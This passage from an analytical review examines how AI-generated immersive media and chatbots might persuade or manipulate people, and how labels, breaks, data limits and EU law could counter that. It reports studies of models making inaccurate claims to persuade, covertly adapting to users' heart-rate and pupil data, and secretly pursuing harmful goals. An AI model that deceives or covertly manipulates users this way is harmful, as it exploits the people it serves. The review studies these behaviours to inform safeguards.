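| Argyle and colleagues | Answers to earlier survey questions | No clear gain |
| *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* | Details of the recipient | Larger donations in one of two studies |

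Researchers may disagree partly because they measure different things. Some favourable studies asked people how persuasive they found a message, but such ratings rarely track how far a message changes minds, according to Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. Among studies that do find a real benefit, Bengio and colleagues put it at roughly 3 percentage points. There is no good average yet, as *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that had explicitly used personalisation.

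Tailoring political arguments based on a short questionnaire probably makes them less than a point more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues' result deserves the most weight because their sample was large and they tried several methods. A good argument may work on most kinds of people. It is less clear what a persuader could do with years of someone's private messages, which would reveal far more than age and party. No study here used anything so detailed, though people already tell chatbots a great deal about themselves.

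### What conversation adds

Conversation is the simplest form of live adaptation, since each reply can depend on what the person just said. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model, an advantage of about 3 to 3.6 points. Argyle and colleagues found no advantage, although their experiments could have detected one that large.

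The amount of information may explain the difference. Argyle and colleagues checked that the arguments were similar in content across their groups. The conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' study lasted nine minutes on average, long enough for the model to say much more than 200 words. Models were also more persuasive when they made more factual claims. If conversation works mainly by delivering more facts, its advantage should disappear when everyone gets the same arguments.

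Researchers could separate the effect of adaptation from the effect of information by having some participants talk with a model and others read a transcript of somebody else's conversation with it. Both groups would receive about the same amount of information, but the model would respond only to the first. Researchers could test immersive drama the same way, with some viewers in headsets watching a version that a model adapts to their own mutterings and others watching a version adapted to somebody else's. If both groups found the drama equally convincing, adapting it to the viewer would not have made it more persuasive.

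An AI that persuades with facts can get many of them wrong. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to persuade people with information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Nobody can check 25 claims during a nine-minute conversation, however critical they are. A talkative AI character could therefore mislead someone who isn't absorbed in the story.

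### The feedback loop

Rosenberg fears a more powerful kind of adaptation that needs no reply from the user. He compares it to a thermostat, which measures a room's temperature, turns the heating on or off, and measures again. In his comparison, the room is a person and the target temperature is a sponsor's goal, such as selling a car. The system tries to influence the person, detects the reaction, adjusts its tactics and tries again.

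In his example, a man who is looking to buy a car sits in a coffeehouse wearing augmented reality glasses. While he looks away, the system places a simulated couple at the next table. They chat about nothing in particular until his eyes or a slight smile show that he is listening, and then they start praising their new car. They say more about performance when he perks up at a mention of the engine, and they drop the sound system when his attention drifts. He never speaks to them, and he thinks he is overhearing ordinary customers.

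Rosenberg expects immersive AI systems to monitor users' faces, voices, pupils, breathing and blood pressure. A platform could also record which tactics worked on a user and reuse them through a new character, whom the user would take for a stranger. It might blend some of the user's features into an avatar's face, since people tend to trust faces that resemble theirs.

This is harder for a persuasive system than it is for a thermostat. A thermostat measures the temperature it controls, but no sensor in a pair of glasses measures a wish to buy a car, so the system has to infer it from signs with many possible causes. Pupils widen with interest, but also with anger, mental effort and dim light. If the sun sets over the virtual harbour while the harbourmaster describes her annuity, the man's pupils will widen whatever he thinks of her. A system could measure attention more easily, but a viewer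 may attend closely to a claim because he thinks it is outrageous.

The loop can still improve persuasion when its readings of people are imperfect, just as a salesman who misjudges half his customers' expressions can still do better than one who never looks at them. How large the advantage would be is still unknown.

### Hidden sensing in a headset

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested part of this loop in *Sensed but Not Told*. They recruited 24 people aged 18 to 40 through a university and gave them a headset that records heart rate and pupil size. Each person rated 20 statements about topics such as education and the cost of living, then picked four on which they had a clear view. Participants discussed each one for six to eight minutes with a chatbot running GPT-4 Turbo, which argued the opposite side aloud in at most two sentences at a time.

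In two of the four conversations, the model received figures showing how much the person's heart rate and pupils had varied during each turn, along with instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt without mentioning the signals. In the other two, it received neither the figures nor the instructions. People wore the same headset throughout, so they could not see any difference between the two kinds of conversation. They first had one conversation of each kind without knowing about the sensing. The experimenter then told them about it, and they had one more of each kind.

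| | Sensing on | Sensing off |
|---|---|---|
| Rated persuasiveness before people were told (1 to 7) | 3.75 | 2.33 |
| Opinion moved towards the chatbot | 25 of 47 | 12 of 46 |
| Opinion did not change | 16 of 47 | 28 of 46 |
| Opinion moved away from the chatbot | 6 of 47 | 6 of 46 |

(The counts cover all four conversations, except three in which the person started with a neutral rating.)

The gap in rated persuasiveness is 1.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). That is a large effect, though even the sensing chatbot scored below the middle of the scale. Sensing also moved opinions about 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale. This result matters more, because ratings of persuasiveness predict opinion change poorly, but it is less certain. Its confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 1.07, so the true effect could be tiny.

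The experiment can't show that reading people's bodies made the chatbot persuasive. Wei and colleagues removed the instruction to infer the user's state along with the data, so the instruction may have caused the effect. The instruction did seem to change how the chatbot talked. On average, 68% of its replies contained a question mark with sensing on, compared with 92% with sensing off. Perhaps people found a chatbot that made statements more convincing than one that kept asking questions.

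In a preliminary test, four researchers blindly compared replies that a model wrote with heartbeat data, an instruction to adapt to the data, both or neither. They saw signs of adaptation to emotion in 251 of 252 judgments when the model had both, but in only 38 of 252 when it had the instruction alone. The data therefore helped change the replies. But a model told to adapt to such data may write emotionally whatever the numbers are. A better control would keep the instruction and secretly give the model another person's heartbeat data. If the chatbot were just as persuasive, its persuasiveness would not depend on the user's own data.

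The effect of telling people about the sensing is just as hard to isolate. After being told, they rated the chatbot as less persuasive in general, and the gap due to sensing shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33. But disclosure always came halfway through the session, so people may have been tired of arguing with a chatbot by the third conversation, although their ratings fell abruptly at that point rather than gradually. Wei and colleagues found no matching drop in how far opinions moved, but with so few participants they could easily have missed one. Knowing about the sensing also didn't make it easy to spot. One participant "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

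The study also doesn't show that headsets make adaptation more dangerous. All participants wore one, so there was no comparison outside virtual reality. There was also little to become absorbed in, because the virtual room was plain and the chatbot had no body. A smartwatch and a laptop might have produced the same result. The arguments didn't vary in quality either, so the study can't show whether sensing made participants worse at telling strong arguments from weak ones or just helped the chatbot put reasonable points more firmly.

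The experiment is worth repeating with several hundred people and a newer model. Even so, it makes Rosenberg's loop more plausible, because it suggests that hidden adaptation might change opinions as well as ratings.

### Finding the people who respond

A persuader could also use data to decide whom to address, instead of what to say. Suppose a drama shifts a tenth of its viewers by 11 points towards annuities and everyone else by 1 point. The average shift is

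0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2 points

An experiment that reported only this average would make the drama look fairly harmless. Now suppose that the firm has a classifier, a program that predicts who will respond strongly. It catches 60% of the responsive viewers and wrongly flags 10% of the others. For 1,000 people, the invented figures work out like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
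| Responsive viewers (shift 11) | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Other viewers (shift 1) | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Average shift | 5.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The flagged group shifts 5 points on average, two and a half times the average for all viewers, even though most people in it are not especially responsive. If the 90 wrongly flagged viewers get a drama that doesn't suit them and shift by 0 points instead of 1, the group's average falls to 4.4.

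Showing the drama only to the flagged group saves 85% of the viewings but gives up more than 60% of the total persuasion. A firm that pays a lot for each viewing would accept that loss, but if another viewing costs almost nothing, the firm might as well show the drama to everybody. Cheap generated media could make such targeting less important, except to someone who wants to keep a campaign away from people who would complain.

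None of these studies demonstrates a classifier this good. If the program's scores follow a bell curve in both groups, they would need to correlate with responsiveness at about 0.42. Personality research suggests that a correlation this high is unlikely, since even absorption and hypnotic suggestibility correlate at only 0.1 to 0.2. With a correlation of 0.2, the program would identify about 27% of the responsive viewers at the same false-alarm rate, and the flagged group would shift by 3.3 points.

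The firm would also have trouble learning who is responsive, because it never sees what the same man would have thought without the drama. If he buys an annuity, he may have been planning to anyway. To find out who is responsive, the firm would have to withhold the drama from a random part of a very large audience and compare those people with similar people who saw it. Big advertising platforms can run such tests, but a small annuity firm probably can't run them alone.

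Simple questions about people's existing views may be more useful to a persuader than personality profiles. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, conversations moved people by 9.4 points on average but moved those who initially disagreed by 15.2, partly because they had further to move. The platform that Rosenberg imagines could also use each person's reactions to earlier pitches. That would work only if people who are easy to persuade about one thing are also easy to persuade about another. Researchers could test this by giving a group several unrelated messages and checking whether the same people are persuaded each time.

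### Persuasion outside the laboratory

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that models can change minds in experiments, and cites a recent one in which chatbots were better than experienced campaigners at getting people to give money. But he thinks persuading people is easier than getting their attention. Experimenters pay people to talk to a chatbot, whereas a campaign has to compete with everything else they could be doing.

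Chen and colleagues make the same point by dividing persuasion into two steps. A person has to receive a message before they can accept it, and most experiments measure only acceptance. Suppose a campaign wants to reach a million voters. If 2% of them agree to talk with its chatbot, and the conversation wins over 10% of those, the campaign gains 2,000 supporters. An advert that reaches half the voters and wins over only 1% of those it reaches gains 5,000.

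In experiments with 10,417 people, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots were about as persuasive as a three-minute video of a teacher and as real campaign adverts. Using simulations that included the cost of reaching people, the researchers estimated $48 to $74 per persuaded voter for chatbots and $100 for ordinary campaigning. However, a campaign would struggle to find enough people willing to talk to a chatbot. Simon cites a later study in which chatbots beat video adverts, so the chatbots' advantage may be growing.

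Bengio and colleagues add that being wrong usually has worse consequences in real life than in a survey. The man risks nothing by moving a slider 10 points towards annuities, but moving his savings could ruin his retirement. Before moving them, he would have to read the paperwork, and would probably see a rival firm's advert or hear his sister's opinion. Exposure to several competing views may limit what any one persuader can achieve.

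Simon's argument about attention is convincing for political chatbots, which few people would seek out for fun, but less reassuring for media that people already choose for other reasons. The man asked for a drama and will give it half an hour, so the firm only needs to pay for a place in it. Companies are starting to put sponsored content into AI chats, according to Bengio and colleagues, and companion apps have tens of millions of users.

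Sponsors of such media could also repeat their message. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month, so a single visit to the harbour would probably leave the man only slightly keener on annuities by then. If he went back every evening, the harbourmaster could bring up annuities again before the effect had faded. The repetition might eventually persuade him, or it might annoy him enough that he asks for a different drama.

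## Labels, warnings and fact-checks

The annuity firm's influence on the man in the headset depends partly on what he doesn't know, so the easiest remedy may be to tell him. Viewers can learn three different things from a notice: that AI generated what they are watching, that it is false, or that somebody is using it to persuade them.

A caption reading "An annuity firm paid for this conversation" would change what the harbourmaster's remark about her sleep means to the man. He would learn nothing new from an AI label, and a fact-checker would find little to refute in the remark. The fake clip of a bank manager needs a different notice, because its viewers mainly need to know that the bank has not run out of money.

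Each kind of notice might fail to help engrossed viewers for a different reason. An AI label can make people less involved in a story, as it did for readers in Chu and Liu's study, but the effect may fade as the plot progresses. A warning that a claim is false helps only if viewers remember it when the claim comes up, and engrossed viewers may not. After a notice about persuasion, the man has to see the harbourmaster as both a woman he likes and an advert.

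The timing of a notice matters for similar reasons. A notice before the drama lets viewers prepare, but they have to remember it. A notice during the drama arrives when they need it but interrupts their involvement, which they may resent. A notice afterwards lets them think calmly, but by then they have already formed an impression. Pressing a key at each error helped Marsh and Fazio's readers more than a warning beforehand did. This slightly favours intervening during the story, although the key press was a task and not a notice.

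### Labels on pictures and arguments

In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) tested labels on 7,579 Americans in two experiments. Each person saw a social media post with a misleading AI-generated image, either unlabelled or with one of several labels. They said how likely they were to share it, did a distracting task, and then rated how much they believed the post's main claim. The table gives the change in belief compared with unlabelled posts, in standard deviations.

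| Label | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | −0.14 | −0.23 |
| Manipulated | −0.27 | Not tested |
| False, according to fact-checkers | −0.23 | Not tested |
| Could mislead people | Not tested | −0.21 |
| AI-generated and could mislead people | Not tested | −0.34 |

(The −0.23 and −0.21 in the second experiment follow from the published averages.)

Every label reduced belief a little. The combined label worked best. Its effect was smaller than the effects of its two parts added together, but that difference could be due to chance. Labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said they would share or like a post.

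All the images were misleading, so the experiments can't show whether the labels would also make people doubt an honest illustration. Wittenberg and colleagues cite earlier research in which an AI label made news headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false, which made people more suspicious without helping them tell the two apart.

AI labels seem to matter less for written arguments. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues with 1,601 Americans. Each person read an AI-written case for a policy position, such as paying college athletes. Some were told the author was an expert AI model, some were told it was a human expert, and some saw no label. The texts moved support by almost 10 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change this effect, although 92% of participants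 said they believed them.

That may be a sensible response, because an argument for paying athletes is as good as its reasons, whoever wrote it, whereas a picture of an arrest is evidence of an arrest only if a camera took it. The researchers had also corrected errors in the texts by hand, so readers who trusted the AI's version were not making an obvious mistake. A label that credits "an expert AI model" is also hardly a warning. The data come from 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since then.

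### A confession that people knew was fake

When a video is the only evidence, knowing that AI made it should matter a great deal. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether it does in three preregistered experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants, reported in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*. Everyone watched a deepfake of a person appearing to confess to a crime or a moral transgression. Some first received an explicit warning that the video was a deepfake. All participants then answered questions about the person's guilt.

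Clark and Lewandowsky's *Seeing is Believing*, a supplement to an earlier version of the paper, describes the one-minute video from the first two experiments. John Carter, a fictional local politician, sits in a bar with a glass of wine and talks quietly to someone off camera. The clip starts and stops abruptly, as if cut from a longer recording.

Most participants relied on the confession when they judged guilt, even if they had received the warning. This was true even of people who said they believed the warning and knew the video was fake. A fake confession gives no information about whether Carter did anything wrong, so viewers who knew it was fake should have judged him as if they had never seen it.

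Clark and Lewandowsky can't rule out that the way they framed the task affected the result. For example, a participant who watches a clip about John Carter and then has to judge his guilt may have little other evidence to use. She may assume that the researchers want an answer based on the clip, and give one without believing what the clip shows. Researchers could test this by giving participants other evidence about Carter, or by paying them for correct verdicts.

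Clark and Lewandowsky conclude only that transparency can't entirely remove a deepfake's influence, so a warning could still reduce it.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* describes another experiment, which used a deepfake witness who accuses someone else of a crime. The researchers tested whether a specific warning would work better alongside other reasons to distrust the witness, and found that it did not. Perhaps evidence that a witness is unreliable adds little once people know she is fake.

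### State v. Horcasitas

An Arizona court has dealt with a similar problem outside the laboratory. In 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation, and a jury later convicted him of manslaughter. At the sentencing hearing on 1 May 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a nearly four-minute video in which her dead brother seemed to address the court. She had written the script, and her husband and a business partner had used AI tools to animate a photograph and recreate his voice.

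The video began with a label: the avatar introduced itself as "a version of Chris Pelkey recreated through AI", according to NPR's *After an Arizona man was shot*. It then told Horcasitas that in another life they could probably have been friends, and that it believed in forgiveness. Martinson (2025), in *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*, reports that Wales chose not to have the avatar forgive him, because she thought that choice was her brother's.

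The judge, Todd Lang, apparently heard forgiveness anyway. He said he loved the video, called its message genuine and spoke of Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" of Horcasitas. He remembered where the words came from, since he also told the family they had let Chris speak from his heart "as you saw it".

Lang imposed 10.5 years for manslaughter. Reports differ on what prosecutors had sought. Pereira's *Murder victim 'speaks' beyond the grave in AI generated video at sentencing* (2025) gives 9.5 years. Bot Mutiny's blog post *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) gives nine years for the prosecution and seven for the defence. Nine is probably right, because it seems to come from the appeal court's opinion, which the post quotes at length. Either way, Lang exceeded the prosecution's request, and he remarked on this himself.

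But prosecutors also wanted Horcasitas to serve a second sentence, for endangerment, after the manslaughter sentence. Lang let the two run at the same time. Martinson reports that Horcasitas therefore faced less total time than prosecutors had requested, even though the manslaughter sentence was longer than they had asked for.

On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the manslaughter sentence and ordered a new one. Horcasitas's lawyer had not objected to the video at the hearing, so the court looked only for fundamental error. It compared the video with photographs from an earlier case, which showed a murdered police officer's children at his grave. Those photographs came close to being unfairly prejudicial. Unlike the video, though, they recorded something that had happened, as the court explains in a passage quoted by Gault (2026) in *Her AI-Generated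 Video Swayed the Judge*.

The state had argued that the video was reliable because Wales knew her brother well and it matched something he had written. The court answered that the video presented her idea of what he would have said as his own words, which "erases the interpretive distance" between the two. The avatar had also called the video "a true representation" of Pelkey, and the court wrote that "No disclaimer could cure that error." The court did not object to the real footage of Pelkey in the same video. Like the court, Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*, treats attribution as the central problem.

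According to Bot Mutiny, Horcasitas argued that the video carried "undue emotional weight", though Gault's headline attributes that statement to the court. The quoted parts of the opinion are based more on reliability than on emotion, so the ruling is not a finding that realistic video overwhelms judges.

The case shows that a plain AI label at the very start may not stop an experienced judge from treating invented words as a dead man's, but it can't establish whether the video lengthened the sentence. The court was sure that the video had played a role but could not tell precisely what it was. Even the direction of its effect is unclear, because a message of forgiveness might make a judge more lenient, while a likeable victim might make him harsher.

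Lang also heard from ten people who spoke for Pelkey, and he said the forgiveness reflected the character he had heard about that day. He might also have believed in it if Wales had read the same script aloud. Wales told Martinson that Lang was "fixated" on the video, but nobody measured his absorption.

Wales plans to deliver the same words at the new hearing without the video, and according to Gault the same judge, Lang, will preside. Because Lang will remember the video and the higher court's ruling, a shorter sentence would prove little about the effect of either.

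### Fact-checks and general warnings

Fact-checks usually reach people after they have watched something, when they are no longer engrossed in it. Michael Hameleers and colleagues tested fact-checks on their deepfakes of Nancy Pelosi and the Dutch politician Sybrand Buma, in experiments that ran over a week in 2021. Some participants read a point-by-point refutation straight after the video, which made them even less likely to believe the footage but did not restore their opinion of the politician (Petrova, 2026, *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*).

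Time reduced the damage to both politicians' reputations more than the refutation did, and most of the damage had faded by the end of the week. That recovery would help a politician less two days before an election than a year before one. Repetition may also matter, since Americans who saw the Pelosi video twice thought worse of her than those who saw it once.

The fake statements were so out of character that most viewers already doubted them, which left little false belief for the fact-checks to correct. The drop in the politicians' reputations must therefore have come from something else, perhaps the unpleasant experience of watching a familiar politician say something extreme. The politicians' own supporters reacted worst. Fact-checks might have more to correct when a fake is subtler and people believe it.

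Other participants read general advice on questioning sources and spotting fabricated news before they watched, but it had almost no effect. An obvious weakness of general warnings is that they don't identify the fake. PsyPost's *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes even with prior warnings* describes an older study in which people had to pick the one deepfake out of five videos. Only 21.6% succeeded, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing.

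### Flagging tactics as they occur

A notice about persuasion can appear during an attempt to persuade. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built a chat interface that does this for conversations with an AI model. When the model uses a manipulative tactic, such as flattery or an appeal to authority, the interface tags the message. In the prototype, users could open the message to see the relevant words highlighted, along with the name of the tactic and the hidden goal it might serve.

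In the study, 488 people asked a model for advice while it secretly pursued a harmful goal. Some used the interface and others had an ordinary chat. Those who used the interface shifted 78% less towards the model's goal than those who had an ordinary chat. They also thought the advice was more biased and the model less ethical.

This is the largest effect of any notice in this section, which makes sense because people learned what the model was doing and what its goal was while they could still respond. But two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it.

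First, every participant talked to a manipulative model, so distrust was always the right response, as it was in the experiments with misleading images. To find out whether the tags improve judgment, researchers would have to wrongly attach some of them to an honest model's advice and check whether people reject that too. Second, the comparison group received no notice. A single sentence at the start, such as "this chatbot is designed to get you to spend your savings", might have produced most of the effect.

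In interviews, 12 people who tried the prototype mostly ignored a panel that listed every tactic used so far, because it held too much information, but they did notice the tags in the conversation itself. One had felt the model pushing but "didn't know how". An early version of the model was so blatant that people recognised the manipulation unaided and lost interest in the explanations, so the researchers made it subtler for the main experiment.

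A drama would be harder to flag than a chat. The harbourmaster's remark about sleeping well contains no flattery or false authority. Much of the firm's influence comes from making her likeable and having her brother lose an argument, which a program that checks one line at a time could easily miss. Disclosing who paid would be simpler and probably more useful, but somebody would have to get that information from the firm.

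### Notices inside a headset

None of these experiments tested a label inside a headset. In the closest study, by Wei and colleagues, headset users rated a chatbot as less persuasive after learning about its hidden sensing. They learned of it between conversations, so the result is weak evidence for how a caption would work in the middle of a drama.

In a headset, the man may be looking at the boats when a caption appears over the harbourmaster, just as headset viewers missed parts of a narration while they looked around. A spoken notice would avoid this problem but might drown out what she is saying. A caption that follows his gaze would stay in view, but he may stop feeling that he is in a harbour, which might reduce her influence even if he never reads the words.

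Researchers could separate the effect of a caption's content from the effect of the interruption by showing some viewers a caption about the sponsor and others an equally intrusive caption about the weather. If both captions reduced persuasion equally, the interruption would explain the effect. Researchers should also vary when the caption appears and check whether it improves discrimination. Testing the same viewers again after they had watched evening dramas for a month would show whether they still read the caption.

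## Limits on design, data and use

Unlike a notice, which leaves the drama unchanged, other safeguards would change the product, for example by ending the session or withholding the man's pulse data from the model that writes the harbourmaster's lines. Each addresses a different premise of the worry about manipulation, and hardly any have been tested in a headset.

### Breaks and stopping points

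The first premise is that generated media can engross people, and breaks limit how long they stay engrossed. The fishing-town drama could end after half an hour, or it could fade to the man's own living room between scenes and let him choose whether to continue.

The best early evidence comes from a study of scrolling. In *I Don't Even Remember What I Read* (2022), Baughan, Zhang and colleagues built an app for reading Twitter, which 43 Americans used for four weeks. One set of features sorted tweets into lists that users had made and showed a label when they reached tweets they had already seen. Another set displayed usage statistics and asked every 20 minutes whether the user wanted to continue. People had each set alone for one week, both for another, and neither for another. From time to time, the app asked how far they agreed that they were using it "without really paying attention to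 what I am doing".

The researchers treat this inattention as a mild, everyday form of dissociation. People reported less of it when they read from lists and when the label showed that they had caught up. The effects look small. On the most natural reading of the statistical model, scores were about 3% lower for lists than for the main feed. Users also chose when to open a list, so alert people may have preferred lists. One user found the 20-minute reminder as forgettable as a cookie notice. Thirteen people used it to leave the app, 28 times in all, and on 22 of those occasions they had already dismissed it at least once.

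*Design Frictions on Social Media* (2024) compared infinite scrolling with a version in which people had to react to each post before they could see the next. The 30 participants recognised more posts with the second version, but most found it frustrating.

Neither study tested judgment, and scrolling inattentively is very different from following a drama closely. A break would also disrupt a drama more than a feed, because a feed has no climax to spoil. If the break comes at a cliffhanger, the man may spend the evening wondering what happens to the harbourmaster, which would benefit the annuity firm.

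### A delay before the decision

If engrossed people judge badly, as the second premise claims, one safeguard could be to have them decide later. A headset could block orders for anything promoted in a session until the next day, and then show the annuity's fees on a plain page. Existing law contains similar ideas. EU consumers can withdraw from most contracts made at a distance within 14 days, or 30 days for personal pensions, and Spain bans campaigning on the day before an election. Unlike a right to withdraw, a delay before the purchase protects people even if they take no action.

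No trial seems to have tested a delay after an immersive pitch, and the indirect evidence is discouraging. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, more than a third of a chatbot conversation's effect remained a month later, so waiting one night may remove little of it. Waiting could even strengthen the effect if the man remembers the message but forgets his reason to doubt it (the sleeper effect), so the next day's page should tell him who paid for the harbourmaster's lines.

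How much a delay matters depends on the decision. A day's wait matters little for an annuity that will last 20 years, but it would prevent ticket sales for tonight's concert. In politics, a regulator could ban immersive campaign adverts in the last few days before a vote, though this would also stop a candidate from using one to answer a late smear.

### Visibly marked promotional characters

Marks address the fourth premise because they reduce the secrecy that often makes influence manipulative. For example, the harbourmaster could have a coloured outline whenever she speaks for the firm. Because her brother's role is to lose the argument, he would need an outline too.

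Rosenberg would go further than marking characters and outlaw avatars that copy the user's own face, voice or mannerisms. He would also regulate changes to a user's surroundings, which an outline around a character would not reveal. For example, augmented reality glasses could brighten the aisle with the expensive products, or hide a homeless encampment behind a virtual construction fence.

Experiments on labels give some reason to think that naming a persuader's goal helps, but nobody seems to have tested outlining persuasive characters in a headset. The outline would spoil some of the drama, and viewers might trust unmarked characters more than they should. A dishonest firm would gain from that trust by leaving its own persuasive characters unmarked.

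### Body data

Two safeguards target live adaptation, which is part of the third premise. The stricter one is a mode with no body sensing. A headset cannot fully offer this, because it must track the head to draw the right picture. Many headsets also track gaze, partly to draw the spot the user is looking at in more detail. A workable version would switch off the heart-rate sensor and keep the other data inside the headset, out of reach of the model that generates the drama. Apple's Vision Pro treats gaze roughly this way, since apps normally learn what a user selects but not where they look.

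The looser safeguard allows the sensors but forbids companies from using heart rate, gaze or pupil size to persuade. Rosenberg proposes limiting the tracking and use of emotional data and requiring a clear notice whenever a system monitors it. He would also stop platforms from storing records of where users go and what they do.

The evidence that body data makes persuasion more effective comes mainly from Wei and colleagues' experiment with 24 people, so the case for both safeguards currently rests more on privacy than on proven influence. The no-sensing mode is the easier of the two to enforce, because an inspector can check whether data leaves the headset but would struggle to prove why a character's tone softened.

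Both safeguards have drawbacks for users. A game that slows down when the player's body shows signs of motion sickness needs the data that the stricter mode would withhold. Neither safeguard would have prevented the original annuity scene, because the man said his objection aloud and generating the brother's lines required only a microphone.

### Bans on optimising for persuasion

The most direct way to address the third and fourth premises is to stop companies from searching for whatever persuades best. Rosenberg would ban the live feedback loops that he compares to a thermostat. A broader ban would also cover changes between sessions, such as when a company tests a thousand versions of the harbourmaster and keeps the one that sells the most. A regulator would enforce this ban by examining what the company's system rewards. If the company uses sales or changes of opinion to shape the next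 version, it is optimising for persuasion.

Evidence from text-based AI suggests that a ban on training models to persuade could have a large effect. Hackenburg and colleagues found that such training increased a model's persuasiveness by as much as 51%, far more than personalisation did.

A broad ban, however, would also catch ordinary advertisers, who compare versions of an advert all the time, and might stop a health service from testing which leaflet gets more people vaccinated. Companies could also evade the ban by changing the stated goal. For example, they could describe a system that maximises the time viewers spend with the harbourmaster as entertainment, even if she recommends annuities throughout. A ban limited to live adaptation for a paying sponsor seems more practical, though it would permit the thousand versions.

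### Stricter defaults for children

Children have seen fewer adverts than adults and know less about sellers' tactics, so the second premise is more plausible for them. By default, a child's account could switch off sponsored characters and body sensing and end each session at a fixed point, and only a parent could change these settings.

Most experiments on presence and persuasion have used adults, so the case for this safeguard rests on caution and what is known about children and ordinary advertising. The main drawback is the need to check ages, which can mean collecting more data about everyone. Families also share headsets, so a child may be using a parent's account. The EU's Digital Services Act already forbids online platforms from showing adverts based on profiling to users they know to be minors.

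### EU law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act contains the rules most relevant to the fishing-town drama. Legislators amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The dates below come from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's page *Prohibited practices*, the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026).

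| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties to inform users and label content (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks, for generators on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |

According to Orrick, systems that reach the market before December 2027 will be exempt from the high-risk duties unless their makers substantially modify them afterwards.

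Article 50 requires a provider to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The man asked for a generated drama, so he presumably knows, but the European Commission's guidelines read the exception narrowly. They treat characters in some single-player games as obviously AI, but not realistic avatars in immersive environments that children or elderly people might mistake for humans. One notice at the start is usually enough, but the guidelines call for periodic reminders in riskier cases, such as those involving immersive settings, financial advice or emotional attachment. The harbourmaster may involve all three.

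Providers must also put machine-readable marks in generated video, and the European Commission counts virtual reality as video. Scenes that exist only for a moment may go unmarked if marking is not technically feasible and users know that AI made them. Since Google DeepMind already watermarks everything Genie 4 generates, other companies may find it hard to claim that marking is not feasible.

If the system infers emotions or intentions from the man's body, its operator must tell him. Article 50 does not require the notice to explain why, though data protection law separately requires information about purposes. A message such as "this experience reads your emotions" could satisfy Article 50 without mentioning annuities. The annuity firm might not have to give him even this notice, because under the guidelines a company that commissions an advert without controlling how the agency uses AI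 is not the operator.

The harbourmaster might also count as a deepfake, since the European Commission includes realistic depictions of people who could plausibly exist. But if the work is evidently fictional, the law requires only a disclosure that doesn't interfere with enjoying it.

Article 50 does not require anyone to tell the man who is paying. The closest provision in the guidelines is that AI agents, such as systems that make bookings or negotiate contracts, should disclose the person they act for. A regulator might apply this to a character who sells annuities. But the guidelines are not binding, and the article itself requires disclosure only of the AI.

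### The annuity drama under Article 5

Article 5(1)(a) bans certain manipulative systems. Its amended text appears in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Suppose the system times the harbourmaster's remarks to moments when the man's pulse is slow, and the drama ends by offering him an annuity. He buys it for €60,000, and it pays €3,300 a year, when a rival's would have paid €3,600. If he lives for another 20 years, he loses €6,000. The table applies each element of the ban to this case.

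| Element | Case against the firm | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Someone markets or uses an AI system | A model generates the drama | None |
| It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | The firm hides its role, and the system times her lines to his pulse | He saw and heard everything she did |
| It appreciably impairs his ability to make an informed decision | He did not know a seller was speaking | The contract listed the fees |
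| He makes a decision he would not otherwise have made | He bought minutes after the last scene | He was already looking for an annuity |
| This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | He loses €6,000 | The annuity is legal and pays what it promised |

The conditions are cumulative, according to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, so a regulator would have to establish every row. The drama is probably not subliminal, since the man can hear the harbourmaster. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reports that the Commission's separate guidelines on Article 5 warn that virtual reality increases the risk of sophisticated subliminal manipulation, but that warning applies better to an image too brief to notice than to a talkative character. The case would therefore depend on manipulation or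 deception.

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques requires intent. Privacy World reads the guidelines as requiring the provider or deployer to intend significant harm when the technique is purposefully manipulative. DLA Piper (2025), summarising a draft of the same guidelines, says that human intent to deceive is not required. The second reading fits the article better, because the article covers systems with the objective "or the effect" of distorting behaviour. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that legislators added unintended effects during drafting. A firm could still argue from the word "purposefully" that the ban does not cover a sales technique its model found by itself.

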